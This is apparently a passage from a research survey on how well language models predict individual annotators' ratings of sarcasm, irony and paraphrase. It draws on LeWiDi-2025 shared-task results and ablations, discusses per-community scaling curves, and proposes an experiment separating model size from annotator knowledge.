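Sorensen and Choi (2025) describe the winning system in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*. They started with the base version of Gemma 3 12B and applied Spectrum Tuning, the method described earlier that trains a model on many varied answers to the same task. They then trained it on each competition dataset, using sequences that each contained one person's ratings. To predict a new rating, they gave the model the person's demographics and as many of that person's past ratings as would fit, usually 16 to 35, followed by the new item.

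Sorensen and Choi also removed parts of the system and tested other sizes of Gemma without the extra training. These models still received the full set of past ratings.

| Version | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, 12B | 0.156 | 0.289 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| No demographics, 12B | 0.156 | 0.295 | 0.122 | 0.268 |
| Only one past rating, 12B | 0.185 | 0.305 | 0.216 | 0.321 |
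| Untrained, 1B | 0.219 | 0.341 | 0.308 | 0.429 |
| Untrained, 4B | 0.201 | 0.351 | 0.174 | 0.314 |
| Untrained, 12B | 0.192 | 0.336 | 0.129 | 0.243 |
| Untrained, 27B | 0.176 | 0.312 | 0.120 | 0.246 |

Removing the demographics made almost no difference, which agrees with Orlikowski and colleagues. Cutting the past ratings to one raised the error on all four datasets. On sarcasm the error rose by 0.029, more than the 0.016 it fell when model size increased from 12B to 27B. On irony it rose by 0.016, less than the 0.024 it fell with the larger model. Increasing model size helped most among the smallest models, especially on paraphrase, where the error fell from 0.308 at 1B to 0.129 at 12B and hardly changed after that. The paraphrase and inference tests have only 50 items each, so small differences in those columns mean little.

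Training could make up for size on the two large datasets, since the full 12B system did better than the untrained 27B model on both sarcasm and irony. But it did not replace past ratings in the prompt. On the paraphrase data, the model had trained on 400 ratings by each annotator and the prompt identified the annotator, yet its error still nearly doubled when the prompt included only one of that person's ratings. Orlikowski and colleagues' model did learn people's habits from an ID number alone, possibly because it had no examples to rely on during training.

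The second-placed team, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), used no training. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, they gave three assistants ten of each annotator's past labels and asked them to predict that annotator's label for a new item. They chose the ten either for their similarity to the new item or to roughly match how often the annotator used each label. The figures below are for the second method, without the annotators' written explanations.

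| | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.172 | 0.300 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.201 | 0.392 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.227 | 0.399 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

On irony, Claude Haiku and Llama did worse than always choosing the most common label. Ignatev and colleagues attribute this to weak support for some of the nine languages. The models did pick up individual annotators' habits from ten examples. One paraphrase annotator used the rating 0 far more often than the others. The models imitated this, and they never predicted 0 for two annotators who rarely used it.

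The models failed more often on items that look straightforward. In one exchange, someone recalls when a silver rupee was a day's salary, and another replies, "How old are you?" More than half the annotators found the reply ironic. On items like this, the models often predicted that everyone would agree. Ignatev and colleagues suspect that a model may never fully reproduce the range of human readings, because following common sense on every item seems to take priority over representing several views.

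Llama 3.1 70B with ten examples did worse on sarcasm and irony than the untrained Gemma 3 12B, which was given an average of about 29 and 16 examples, respectively. This fits the idea that information about the person can matter more than model size. But the two models also come from different families, and Llama is instruction-tuned, while Gemma is a base model. Sorensen and Choi also based the prediction on the probabilities of all the labels, whereas Ignatev and colleagues used one written answer.

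### One curve for every community

The scaling curves in earlier sections plot one score against size, with everyone's answers pooled. Diaz and Madaio (2023), in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, object that such a curve assumes a single standard of quality for all communities. Their argument has four steps:

1. A score reflects the people whose data went into the evaluation.
2. As an evaluation dataset grows, it includes more communities.
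3. Communities can hold incompatible views of what a good output is.
4. The risk that one score misrepresents some of them therefore grows with the data.

The argument mainly concerns the amount of data, but the problem also arises with model size. In the earlier example, 90% of group 1 and 30% of group 2 find a post offensive. If a small model predicts 45% for everyone and a large model predicts 60%, the overall gap falls from 0.15 to zero, even though the gap for group 2 doubles from 0.15 to 0.30. The gap for group 1 falls from 0.45 to 0.30.

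An obvious reply, which Diaz and Madaio propose themselves, is to draw a separate curve for each group. There is some evidence that these curves would differ. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a finding that the performance gap between some varieties of English and others grew with model size when the amount of training data was fixed. This finding concerns how well models handle a dialect, not how well they predict what its speakers find offensive, but it is a reason to doubt that a pooled curve describes every group.

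Separate curves leave two difficulties. The first is choosing the groups, because people belong to several at once, communities form and dissolve, and some vulnerable communities do not want anyone to collect data about them. Orlikowski and colleagues' results also suggest that a demographic group may be a poor guide to how its members rate a text. The second is that the groups may want different measures. One community may care most about abuse that stays up, and another about harmless posts in its own dialect that a platform removes, so plotting the same score for both would not capture what each cares about.

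The second difficulty matters less for prediction than for decisions. A model can correctly predict both 90% for one group and 30% for the other, but the groups' values conflict when a platform must either remove the post or leave it up. Separate curves can therefore show whether larger models predict each group better, but not whose judgement a platform should follow.

### Size or knowledge of the annotator

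A larger model could in principle better predict how groups disagree when given only a group's name in the prompt, because its training text may show how, for example, religious and secular people differ. The facts needed to predict an individual's labels are mostly absent from both the training text and the post. Increasing a model's size cannot reveal that a particular annotator tolerates swearing, although a larger model might learn more from ten of that person's past labels.

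The existing studies each cover half of the question. Sorensen and Choi varied size with the past ratings always present, and varied the past ratings at a single size. The comparison of Llama 8B and 70B varied size with demographic descriptions but no past ratings. A test that could separate the two explanations would vary both together, giving four or five sizes of one model family the same items with

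- the text alone;
- the text and a description of the annotator;
- the text and ten of the annotator's past labels;
- the text and ten labels by a different annotator.

The last condition, which gives the model a stranger's labels, is a control, because examples also teach a model how the scale works. The results show that the model has learned about a person only if it predicts their labels better from their own examples than from a stranger's. The annotators should be new to the model, and some should label the same items twice to measure their consistency, since a model cannot be expected to predict people's labels better than their own earlier labels do.

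The chatbot safety data that Orlikowski and colleagues used would suit most of this test, because about 100 people with known traits rated all 350 conversations. If a person's own labels improve predictions about equally at every model size, and size adds little without them, the models lack information about that person, and a platform would learn more by asking its users to rate a few posts than by paying for a larger model. If the benefit of those labels grows with size, a test without past labels will underestimate what larger models can do. If predictions for each group improve with size from the description alone, larger models do capture more of how groups differ, even if they still cannot predict which member of a group will object.
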